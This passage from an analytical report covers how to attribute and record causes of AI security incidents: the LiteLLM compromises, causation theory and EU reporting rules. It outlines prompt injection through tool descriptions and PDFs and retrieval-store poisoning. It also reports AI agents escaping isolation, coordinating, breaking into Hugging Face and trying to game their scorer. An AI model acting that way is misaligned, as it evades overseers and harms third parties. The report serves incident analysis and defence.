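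After March, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and rebuilt its release process. In a later post, *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM acknowledges that this work did not prevent the second attack and discusses why. Comparing the changes LiteLLM announced in March with the October attack chain shows where each change fell short.

| Repair after March | What it protects against | What happened in October |
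|---|---|---|
| Run security scans and tests in isolation | A malicious scanner that reads release credentials | The attacker did not need a malicious scanner |
| Keep testing and release in separate repositories | An attacker who has reached only the testing side | The owner's token opened both |
| Publish to PyPI without a long-lived credential | Theft of a publishing token | The attacker made the official pipeline publish the package |
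| Make Docker version tags permanent | Replacement of an existing release | The attacker published a new version |
| Sign Docker images | Fakes made outside the official pipeline | The official pipeline signed the malicious release |

These repairs partly worked. The approval rules on the release repository blocked the attacker's first attempt, and publishing without a stored credential closed the direct route to PyPI that the company suspected in March. The attacker had to go through the official pipeline, which meant making conspicuous changes that an alert could have caught. But the repairs depended on nobody hostile controlling LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and the Agent Platform's token gave the attacker that control.

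LiteLLM released its first version from the new pipeline on 30 March and leaked the master key 58 days later, in May. Replacing credentials in March could not protect against this later leak. LiteLLM also needed a continuing procedure for handling leaked keys, including a check that revocation had worked.

A broader diagnosis in March might have helped. In both attacks, a program held a credential that allowed much more than its task required, or one that hostile code could read. The principles LiteLLM published with its new pipeline included limiting what each package could access and reducing the number of sensitive settings. The company applied these principles to releases. Applying them to the Agent Platform as well would have ruled out storing an owner's token there.

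Detection had not improved enough either. In March, an outside company was the first to alert PyPI, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). In October, an outsider again reported the attack before LiteLLM knew of it, and the malicious package stayed up more than twice as long as in March. None of the five repairs in the table added an alarm for the use of stolen credentials.

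In mid-November, LiteLLM also stopped signing releases with a stored key, so there is no longer a signing key for an attacker to steal. This change would not have stopped the October release, because the company's own pipeline signed it. Restricting the Agent Platform's token and protecting the release settings from a single compromised owner would address that attack more directly.

### What still rests on the company's account

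Outsiders have confirmed part of the story. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) identified the package as malicious about two hours after the release. Other security companies examined its code, and the leaked configuration file was in a public repository. This is good evidence that LiteLLM published the key and distributed malware, but not that the two events are connected.

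The evidence for that connection is mainly in LiteLLM's internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check that the attacker first got in on 10 October using the May key, or that the platform held the owner's token. The attacker also deleted the records of several jobs, so investigators may have had to reconstruct those steps from other logs. Jensen and Wang say they are confident of the sequence.

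LiteLLM's account is more believable where it embarrasses the company, which had little to gain by inventing an unrevoked key or an unrestricted owner's token. Claims that limit the company's responsibility deserve more caution, such as the claims that the relaxed approval rule made no real difference and that customers using the private enterprise release were unaffected. LiteLLM could support the first by publishing the relevant entries from its GitHub audit log, and the second by letting an outside firm compare the enterprise packages with their source code.

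The security firm Trail of Bits has since reviewed LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities. That review may prevent other attacks, but finding faults in the current code differs from checking how someone used a stolen key in October. The attacker's identity is also unknown. Martin reports that investigators later linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP and that Australian police have charged two alleged members, but nobody has publicly tied the group to the October release.

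## Naming one cause or several

The table for the LiteLLM compromise lists nine causes in four categories. If an incident form had room for only one cause, the analyst would have to leave out the other eight. Accident investigators have argued for decades about whether anyone should single out one cause.

### Why organizations want one cause

Naming one cause makes it clear who has to act. The LiteLLM table lists seven likely owners. If a report divides the problem among all seven, each can reasonably expect the others to fix the worst of it. If the report names the owner's unrestricted token as the primary cause, the Agent Platform team has to fix it, and a manager can ask next month whether the team has done so.

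Statistics are also easier to read when each incident is assigned one cause, because the shares add up to 100 per cent. When incidents can have several, an analyst who lists nine causes affects the totals more than one who lists two. Incident data are already hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues find that differences in how organizations define, categorize and report AI incidents limit what the field can learn from them.

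Having to choose also makes analysts think harder. Someone who can tick every box never has to decide which condition mattered most.

In their survey of attacks on AI agents, Truong-Le and colleagues assign each attack to a single class according to its decisive mechanism. In one of their examples, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and the agent obeys them when choosing which tool to use. They class this as an attack on the tool interface because manipulating that interface was decisive, even though the attack resembles prompt injection.

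For a compound incident, the researchers first decide whether the evidence describes one attack or several. They split the incident if part of it amounts to a separate process, for example one in which the attacker used a different kind of access or inserted hostile material at a different point. They do not split it just because it passed through several stages or caused several kinds of harm. They then give each attack one class, so a compound incident can have several classes.

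An analyst applying this rule to LiteLLM could treat the theft of the engineers' tokens and the change to the release pipeline as two attacks, or as two stages of one. The choice affects the statistics. When the survey's researchers count attacks, attacks on tools are the largest class, with 70 of 284, against 57 for prompt injection. When they count papers, prompt injection leads, with 38 papers against 21 for attacks on tools. They also warn that these figures reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how common the attacks are in practice.

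### Why accident researchers object

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, rejected the idea of a root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that complex systems always contain many small faults, and that an accident happens only when several of them combine. He thought people single out one fault because they want something specific to blame.

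An outage at one of LiteLLM's customers in September 2026 fits this description, although nobody attacked the system. The customer's gateway servers ran out of memory, with one process growing to 61 gigabytes. According to LiteLLM, this required two simultaneous failures. The customer's AI provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying, and a separate data store was unreachable, so the gateway logged the growing record of those retries in full. A one-line change to LiteLLM's code in August had made that record roughly double in size with every retry.

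An analyst could name the faulty one-line change as the root cause, but a record that named only that would give readers no reason to ask how a finished fix missed the release. LiteLLM's engineers had merged the fix on 3 September, and two days later the company declared the affected version stable without it.

Other critics object to the "five whys", a method associated with the carmaker Toyota. Investigators ask why a problem occurred, then ask why about each answer, for about five rounds. In *The Infinite Hows* (2014), John Allspaw, then head of infrastructure and operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued that "why" pushes people towards a single line of causes and often towards a culprit. He preferred to ask how events unfolded, because people then describe what they saw and did. Alan Card, a patient-safety researcher, argued in *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) that the method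 allows only one path and one root cause, and that it assumes without good reason that the most distant cause is the best place to intervene.

Two teams analyzing the LiteLLM attack could agree on every fact and on the first three answers, yet reach different root causes because they worded a later answer differently.

| Question | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Why did users receive malware? | LiteLLM's pipeline published it | LiteLLM's pipeline published it |
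| Why did the pipeline do that? | The attacker had redirected it to a lookalike repository | The attacker had redirected it to a lookalike repository |
| Why could the attacker redirect it? | The attacker had the owner's token | The attacker had the owner's token |
| Why was that possible? | A leaked key opened the platform that held the token | The token carried all the owner's powers |
| Why was that so? | Nobody had revoked the key | Staff had given the platform a personal token instead of a limited service account |

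The first team would improve the procedure for leaked keys and the second would redesign the platform's access. LiteLLM needed both repairs.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to treating an accident as a chain of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that the start of the chain is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add an earlier event. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, because they know how to fix it, or because naming it is politically acceptable. Leveson would ask which safety constraints the system was supposed to enforce and why its controls, including its managers and regulators, failed to enforce them. At LiteLLM, one such constraint might be that no single credential can change what the company publishes. Investigators would then examine everything that allowed a single credential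 to do this, from GitHub's handling of tokens to the lack of a review for experimental systems.

### What each side can answer

The critics can solve the problem of ownership without naming one cause by giving each repair an owner and a deadline, as CoSAI recommends. This does not set priorities, so a company with nine repairs to make and time for three this month still has to rank them.

Supporters of naming a single cause can accept Cook's full account of how accidents happen. They can treat the primary cause as a decision about what to repair first, without claiming that the other conditions were unimportant. But database readers who see only "cause: stolen token" may well take it as a complete explanation, so the record has to make clear that the entry identifies only what to repair first.

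A long list of causes can also mislead people. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM reported that the attacker had to "compromise multiple independent security controls", which suggests a well-defended company that was unlucky several times. But the controls were not independent, because the owner's token could override the release repository's protections. Someone who asked which condition mattered most might have noticed this sooner.

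Forced choices have a similar weakness. An analyst with poor evidence must still choose, and even trained coders applying the same rule sometimes choose differently. Leveson's approach avoids this, but it takes more time and expertise than most teams can devote to a small leak, so it makes sense to reserve it for serious incidents.

Critics of naming a single cause are right about how accidents happen. But an organization also has to decide what to do next, and a list of nine equally ranked causes is little help with that.

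### Two documents that were each sufficient

The but-for test fails when an attacker does more than necessary. Suppose someone plants two documents in the insurer's retrieval store, each giving the same false excess for flood claims, and the chatbot reads both and repeats the figure. If investigators imagine either document away, the chatbot still gives the wrong answer because of the other. Neither document passes the test, although the answer would have been right if both had been absent.

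The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of "actual causation" that handles such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out its three requirements, which in plain words are:

1. The condition was present and the outcome happened.
2. Investigators can find some change to the other conditions after which the outcome depends on this one. With the condition present the outcome still happens, and without it the outcome does not.
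3. The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary. For example, "the document and the customer's spelling mistake" is not a cause if the document is enough by itself.

To test whether the first planted document caused the chatbot's answer, investigators imagine the second one removed. The answer then depends entirely on the first document, so the first document counts as a cause. The second document counts by the same reasoning. To avoid counting too many things as causes, the second requirement also includes a check that the cause still produces the outcome when investigators restore the steps in between to what actually happened.

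That check matters if the insurer's software passes only the best-matching document to the model. If the first document ranked higher, the model never read the second. Removing the first would have let the second take its place, so the first still fails the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern discuss an equivalent case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Only her throw is the cause, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In the insurer's case, the first document is the cause, and the second is a hazard that somebody should delete.

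Investigators get this result only if they include the step in which a document reaches the model. If they record only that both documents were in the store, both count as causes. They therefore need a log of what the chatbot retrieved as well as a list of the store's contents.

The NESS test, from the legal scholar Richard Wright, gives the same answer when the model read both documents, and responders can apply it without any mathematics. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the formal account. Under the test, a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". The first document and a chatbot that trusts its store are together enough to produce the wrong answer, but the chatbot alone is not, so the document is a cause.

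Halpern also reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, because this affects what people call a cause. In the insurer's original leak, the suspended inspection was a departure from routine, while the records tool's ability to fetch any customer's file was normal. Investigators are likely to notice the departure first, which is a good reason to check the permanent conditions deliberately.

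### Scoring the causes

Chockler and Halpern extend this account with a degree of responsibility, which measures how close the outcome came to depending on one condition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the condition. A condition that is not a cause scores 0. The outcome depends on one of the two planted documents only after investigators remove the other, so k = 1 and each document scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

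| Situation | k | Score of each cause |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document, with no substitute | 0 | 1 |
| Two planted documents, each sufficient | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ten planted documents, each sufficient | 9 | 1/10 |
| Eleven people vote for a candidate who wins 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| Six people vote for a candidate who wins 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| Three weaknesses, all of them necessary | 0 | 1 |

The voting examples come from Chockler and Halpern, and they match the common feeling that a voter matters more in a close election. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites research that found the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

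In the last row of the table, the three weaknesses that TanStack considered necessary would each score 1, so the scores don't help someone writing an incident record choose between them. This usually happens when an attack has to pass several defences. The scores also aren't shares of a whole, since those of the six winning voters add up to 6. And an attacker could reduce each document's score to 1/10 by planting ten copies, although the insurer's failure to check its documents would be just as serious.

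The result also depends on how investigators describe the incident. In the case of the thrown rocks, Suzy's throw scores 1/2 in a model that includes only who threw. It can score 1 in a more detailed model that also includes whose rock hit, but the score is 1/2 again if the analyst excludes the odd possibility that Billy throws accurately and misses. Two analysts could disagree in the same way about the insurer's documents, and each could defend their calculation.

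*Responsibility and Blame* proves that calculating the score can be very hard for large models, but a computer could easily handle nine conditions. The difficulty is supplying the facts, because nine conditions that can each be present or absent give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and investigators may have to judge what would have happened in many of them. In the LiteLLM table, the effect of the relaxed approval rule is uncertain even when that condition is considered alone.

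The score is also limited because it considers only the smallest set of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that it ignores how many sets a condition belongs to. Suppose an attacker can get records out of the insurer's chatbot by email or through a web link. To stop the leak, the insurer must make the one repair that blocks email and at least one of two repairs that each block the link. All three missing repairs score 1/2, even though the email repair is essential and each link repair has a substitute.

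The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. For the insurer, it would mean considering every order in which engineers could make the three repairs and counting how often each repair is the one that stops the leak. The email repair stops the leak in four of the six orders and each link repair in one, which gives values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This is a better guide to what to fix, but it needs the same detailed knowledge of what would have happened.

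Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible. If the insurer's manager thought there was a 5 per cent chance that suspending inspections would be decisive in a leak, and no chance of a smaller effect, the degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If a competent manager would have put the chance at 40 per cent, a critic could argue for 0.4. The formula does not determine which belief to use, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so it would be a poor basis for discipline.

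The scores are more useful for finding weak points in a design. Chockler and Halpern suggest that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for a failure. Engineers could examine any fault that scores 1 and ask whether a second control could guard against it.

### Four rules for choosing a primary cause

The scores often tie, so an organization that wants to name one primary cause needs a rule for choosing it. Four plausible rules select four conditions from the LiteLLM table, each in a different category.

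| Rule | Condition it selects | Category | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest preventable failure | LiteLLM published the master key in May | Human or process failure | Someone can usually find an earlier failure |
| Decisive mechanism | The attacker changed the source that the release pipeline used | Pipeline integrity failure | The answer stays close to the attack technique |
| Last control that could have stopped it | Nobody acted on the overridden protections before the release | Detection gap | Almost any incident could have had one more alarm |
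| Repair that prevents most recurrences | The Agent Platform held the owner's unrestricted token | Architecture vulnerability | The analyst has to predict future attacks |

Even with a rule, analysts must use judgment. The release approval came after the attacker had overridden the protections, so it might seem to be the last control. But if Jensen and Wang are right that the attacker could have removed the approval rule anyway, the missing alert is the better choice. An analyst who doubted them would choose the relaxed approval rule, a human or process failure.

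The earliest preventable failure is also uncertain. If staff gave the platform the owner's token before anyone published the key, that decision came first. An analyst could go back further, to the decision to build the platform.

Of the four criteria, choosing the cause whose repair would prevent the most recurrences is the most useful for an organization's own records, because it identifies something worth fixing. It is also the closest to what "root cause" means. But a team can favour the repair it already wanted to make, so it should record which future attacks that repair would stop. For example, restricting the owner's token would limit the harm from any breach of the platform, while revoking the May key would have stopped only an attacker who had that key.

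Classifications by decisive mechanism are easier to compare between organizations because they require no forecast. A shared database could reasonably use this rule even if its contributors use a different one internally.

### How a common cause can disappear

The rule for choosing a primary cause can remove a whole category from the statistics. Suppose the insurer has ten incidents in a year. Its analysts record every contributing cause and choose the primary one by decisive mechanism.

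| Category | Incidents where it is primary | Incidents where it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture vulnerability | 4 | 6 |
| Data provenance failure | 2 | 3 |
| Supply-chain compromise | 2 | 2 |
| Pipeline integrity failure | 1 | 2 |
| Human or process failure | 1 | 5 |
| Detection gap | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 26 |

The second column includes the primary causes, and its total exceeds ten because most incidents have several causes. A detection gap contributed to 8 of the 10 incidents but was never the primary cause. This is likely when the primary cause is chosen by the attack's mechanism, because missing monitoring rarely makes an attack work.

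A finance director might cut the monitoring budget after seeing only the first column, or spend everything on monitoring after seeing only the second, although the gap may have added only a few minutes in some of the eight incidents. The insurer would have to estimate how much harm faster detection could have prevented in each case before deciding.

If the analysts had chosen the last control that could have stopped each attack, detection gaps might have come first in most of the same ten incidents.

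### The break-in at Hugging Face

The people who name an incident's cause may have an interest in the answer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI, the evaluator METR and the state of California have explained the incident differently.

OpenAI initially reported that its agents had broken in on their own to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits OpenAI's August technical report with good practical steps on training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response, but finds little reflection in it on the company's decisions or safety culture.

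METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' motives. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, published under the same title, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

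In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). This allegation, which a court has yet to judge, places the cause in the company's decisions.

| Account | Why the break-in happened | What it suggests repairing | Interest that could affect the answer |
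|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early account | The agents wanted the benchmark's solutions | Protection of the answers, and the agents' willingness to cheat | The company faces lawsuits and has reason to prefer a technical explanation |
| METR's investigation | The agents wanted to understand the scoring | The training and test conditions that produced this motive | METR studies agents' behaviour and depends on companies for access |
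| California's lawsuit | OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards against a foreseeable attack | The company's safeguards and the decisions behind them | The state has to show that OpenAI was at fault |

Each party puts first the condition that its own work concerns. That interest does not prove its account wrong, and the three accounts are largely compatible. If the agents had pursued high scores less strongly, they would have had less reason to attack. If the isolation had worked, they could not have coordinated or reached Hugging Face. If OpenAI had required stronger safeguards before the test, the isolation might have worked.

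OpenAI and METR disagree more directly about motive, and this affects which fix would work. Hiding the answers more securely would help against agents that wanted to steal them, but would do little about agents that wanted to understand the scorer. METR's explanation has better support because its investigators examined the agents' records in detail. Those records are imperfect evidence, though, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

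The terms of the investigation also limited what it could explain. Wijk and colleagues set out to study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so their findings concern the agents more than the managers. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code. An investigation that covered both events might give more weight to what the company did between them.

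OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has itself urged companies to let independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of serious incidents.

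Hugging Face needs a different record from OpenAI's. The agents' motives and the gaps in OpenAI's safeguards explain why the agents attacked and why OpenAI did not stop them. Hugging Face's root cause is whatever weakness let the agents in, because it would have to fix that weakness even if the next attacker were human.

### Marking one cause without losing the others

A workable compromise is to record every contributing cause and mark one of them as primary under a stated rule. The organization should choose the rule before an incident, when nobody knows whom it will embarrass. Each record can then follow the same steps:

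1. List every condition that passes the but-for test. Where several conditions were each sufficient, test them as a group and use the NESS test for each one.
2. Mark conditions as open if the evidence cannot settle whether they contributed.
3. Apply the selection rule, name it in the record and give the reason for the choice in a sentence.
4. Give every repair an owner, including repairs for causes that are not primary.

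Someone who isn't responsible for any of the likely repairs should choose the primary cause, and anyone who disagrees should be able to add a note. If the rule gives no clear answer, the primary cause should stay "undetermined" while work on the known repairs goes ahead.

If the primary cause is the one whose removal would prevent most recurrences, then for LiteLLM it would be the Agent Platform's unrestricted owner token, an architecture vulnerability. The published key, the failure to revoke it, the altered pipeline and the detection gaps would be listed as contributing causes, and the relaxed approval rule would stay open. A database that selects the primary cause by decisive mechanism could mark the altered pipeline instead, from the same record. If LiteLLM later changed its rule, it could re-mark its old incidents from the full lists of causes, which it could not do if each record contained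 only one.

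## Recording, reporting and counting causes

After investigators choose a primary cause, they need to record it so that later readers can check and correct it. The same record can also be used to report to a regulator, warn other organizations, or count causes across many incidents.

### A model record

The insurer's record of the forty leaked addresses might look like this. The dates and test results are as imaginary as the insurer.

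| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | On 3 November 2026 the chatbot gave one customer the names and addresses of 40 others |
| Attack technique | Indirect prompt injection, hidden in an uploaded PDF |
| Contributing causes | The records tool fetches any customer's file (architecture vulnerability). The model follows instructions in retrieved text (architecture vulnerability, no complete fix). The tool has no limit on bulk lookups (architecture vulnerability). No software checks answers for other people's addresses (detection gap) |
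| Open | Would the suspended file inspection have caught the PDF? If so, add a human or process failure and a data provenance failure |
| Primary cause | The records tool's access |
| Rule used | The cause whose repair would prevent most recurrences |
| Evidence | A trace links the question, the PDF and 40 lookups. In replays, addresses leaked in 27 of 30 runs with the original tool and in none of 30 with a restricted one |
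| Confidence | High for the tool's access; medium for the missing answer check, which the security team has tried only on this leak |
| Access level | Grey-box, plus the model's weights; no access to the supplier's training data |
| Not examined | Files whose retrieval logs had expired; other software that uses the same staff account |
| Repairs and owners | Restrict the tool to the logged-in customer and cap lookups (chatbot team, done). Check answers before customers see them (security team, by 15 January). Test the inspection on hidden text (claims manager, by 15 December) |
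| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the supplier announces a better defence against prompt injection |
| Version | 2, dated 20 November 2026. Version 1 gave the cause as "unknown" |

The "not examined" field stops readers from assuming that investigators checked everything and found nothing else. If someone later finds a second malicious PDF among the older files, readers can see that it doesn't contradict the first investigation.

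The version field keeps earlier diagnoses visible, as LiteLLM's dated correction did.

The insurer could add further fields from the form that Bieringer and colleagues designed. One distinguishes a weakness found in testing from an attack on a working system. Another lists the security measures that failed to prevent the incident, which would warn other organizations not to rely on those measures alone. The researchers describe their questions as an ideal set and are open to a shorter one, so a small company could reasonably start with the fields above.

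### Sharing a record safely

Other organizations can learn from the insurer's record without knowing whose addresses leaked. They mainly need the attack technique, the causes, the repairs and a summary of the evidence. Which other details to include depends on who will read the record.

| Information | Public version | Version for trusted recipients | Internal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes, selection rule and confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
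| Repairs | Once they are in place | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the organization | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Exact model version | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the attack | Only a description | After removing personal details | Yes |
| Customers' details, passwords and keys | No | No | Only where investigators need them, under restricted access |

Removing customers' names from the public version may not be enough to hide their identities. If it mentioned forty flood claims in one small town, neighbours could work out who made them. Hashing policy numbers also requires care, because anyone can hash every possible eight-digit number and look for a match.

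Sharing less also makes an incident harder to reproduce. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that full reproducibility conflicts with a company's interest in keeping its model secret. They suggest identifying the exact version of a model without releasing its weights, or letting a trusted third party hold the sensitive material. They would also allow reporters to use a pseudonym or stay anonymous. Anonymity may encourage people to report embarrassing causes, but it makes follow-up questions difficult unless an intermediary can pass them on.

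MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, also runs a voluntary scheme for sharing AI incidents, separate from the public case studies in ATLAS. As launched in October 2024, it lets any organization submit an incident through a website, and participating organizations receive reports with identifying details removed. Bieringer and colleagues, who developed their form at the same time, favour sharing more detail than MITRE's scheme does, particularly about a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures. This detail would help with cause analysis, since a report that omits the supply chain may not show who controlled an altered component.

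Participants can use such a scheme to warn each other, but outsiders can't use it to count causes because they don't see the reports. Even participants would have an unrepresentative sample, because the reports would come from organizations that noticed an attack and chose to report it.

### What European rules ask about causes

Two sets of EU rules cover serious AI incidents. One applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, if they are legally classified as posing a systemic risk. The other applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or recruitment.

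Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes Commitment 9 of the code, under which signatories should provide a root-cause analysis along with the timeline, harm, chain of events, model's involvement and any corrective action. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and give users a clear way to report them.

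The European Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. It follows the list of information in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems and applies a narrower test of cause. According to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, a report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider could therefore have to report that its system caused the harm before knowing why the system failed.

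The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a legal version of the advice to copy evidence before changing anything.

| | Code of practice, Commitment 9 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
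| First report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Within 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Later reports | Every 4 weeks until resolution, and a final report within 60 days after it | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
| Dates | Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 | In force since 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems apply later |

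The last entry results from an amendment the EU adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, its official law website. The amendment postpones the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, shows that the amendment postponed only part of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it already formally applies. But the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until December 2027 a provider could argue that it has nothing to report under Article 73.

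Guidance on Article 73 is also late. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft and a template for consultation until 26 September that year. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models. It advises companies subject to both duties to align their processes where they can.

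Some US states have similar deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues report that California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft of weights that caused neither would not qualify under that clause. New York has adopted the same definition.

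### Early deadlines and slow diagnosis

A short reporting deadline lets authorities warn other potential victims and may make a company save evidence it would otherwise lose. But a company that has to explain an attack within days may report its first guess. Under a two-day limit, LiteLLM could have reported its mistaken theory about server logs as the root cause.

The break-in at Hugging Face took longer to explain. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own. METR's findings about the agents' motives did not appear until late August, about six weeks after the first disclosure.

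Both sets of EU rules allow for this delay. Article 73 permits an incomplete first report, and the code gives signatories much more time for analysis before their later reports are due. For example, if a signatory discovered a cybersecurity breach on 1 March and resolved it on 20 April, its first report would be due by 6 March and its final one by 19 June, 110 days after the discovery.

The first report should give the facts investigators have confirmed, the causes they are considering, and the tests they plan to run. If they write "unknown" for the cause, they can replace it later without having misled anyone. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, reports that the Commission considers it essential for providers to track and document relevant information before a serious incident occurs. Good records would let investigators confirm more before the first deadline.

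Reporting deadlines help only if an event is reportable. OpenAI filed an EU incident report after AI agents hijacked a German wiki, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has publicly explained which obligation the company was meeting. TNW points out that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without causing measurable harm, and that such an event has no obvious deadline.

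Article 55 may also not cover models that a company uses only internally, because it applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that an unreleased internal model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A company's duty to report could therefore depend on which model investigators hold responsible, and they may not know that by the deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

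Regulators can also ask for more information about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safeguards in response. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups argue that the strictest obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Similarly, a regulator without access to the logs has little means of checking a provider's root-cause analysis.

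### Testing whether analysts agree

Before anyone counts causes, two analysts should classify the same incidents independently. Their raw agreement is the share of incidents they gave the same label. Some of these matches would occur by chance, especially if both analysts use one label often.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

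The expected agreement is the product of the two analysts' shares for each category, added up across all categories. Suppose each analyst labels 30 per cent of incidents as architecture vulnerabilities, 20 per cent as human or process failures, 20 per cent as detection gaps and 10 per cent as each of the other three categories. The expected agreement is then 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.20.

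If raters agree on 70 per cent of incidents and would agree on 20 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.625. They achieved 62.5 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

High raw agreement can arise largely by chance when one label dominates. Suppose two analysts use two labels, and each gives "architecture vulnerability" to 90 per cent of incidents. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they agree on 85 per cent of incidents, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

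The precision of the kappa estimate also depends on the number of incidents. If the 70 per cent came from 14 matches in 20 incidents, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa would run from 0.37 to 0.88. With 100 incidents, it would run from 0.51 to 0.74. Twenty incidents are enough to find confusing definitions but too few to show that a scheme is reliable.

This form of kappa suits records with one label per incident, such as the primary cause. For lists of contributing causes, analysts can calculate kappa separately for each category, based on whether each analyst marked that category as present. Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy, so two analysts who believe the same mistaken press release can agree perfectly.

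Published figures for agreement between coders of AI incidents are rare. *Agents of Chaos* reports a kappa of 0.75 for two people coding attack mechanisms from research papers and similar sources. Together with their raw agreement of 78.62 per cent, this implies that about 14 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. Coding causes could be harder because the evidence is often missing.

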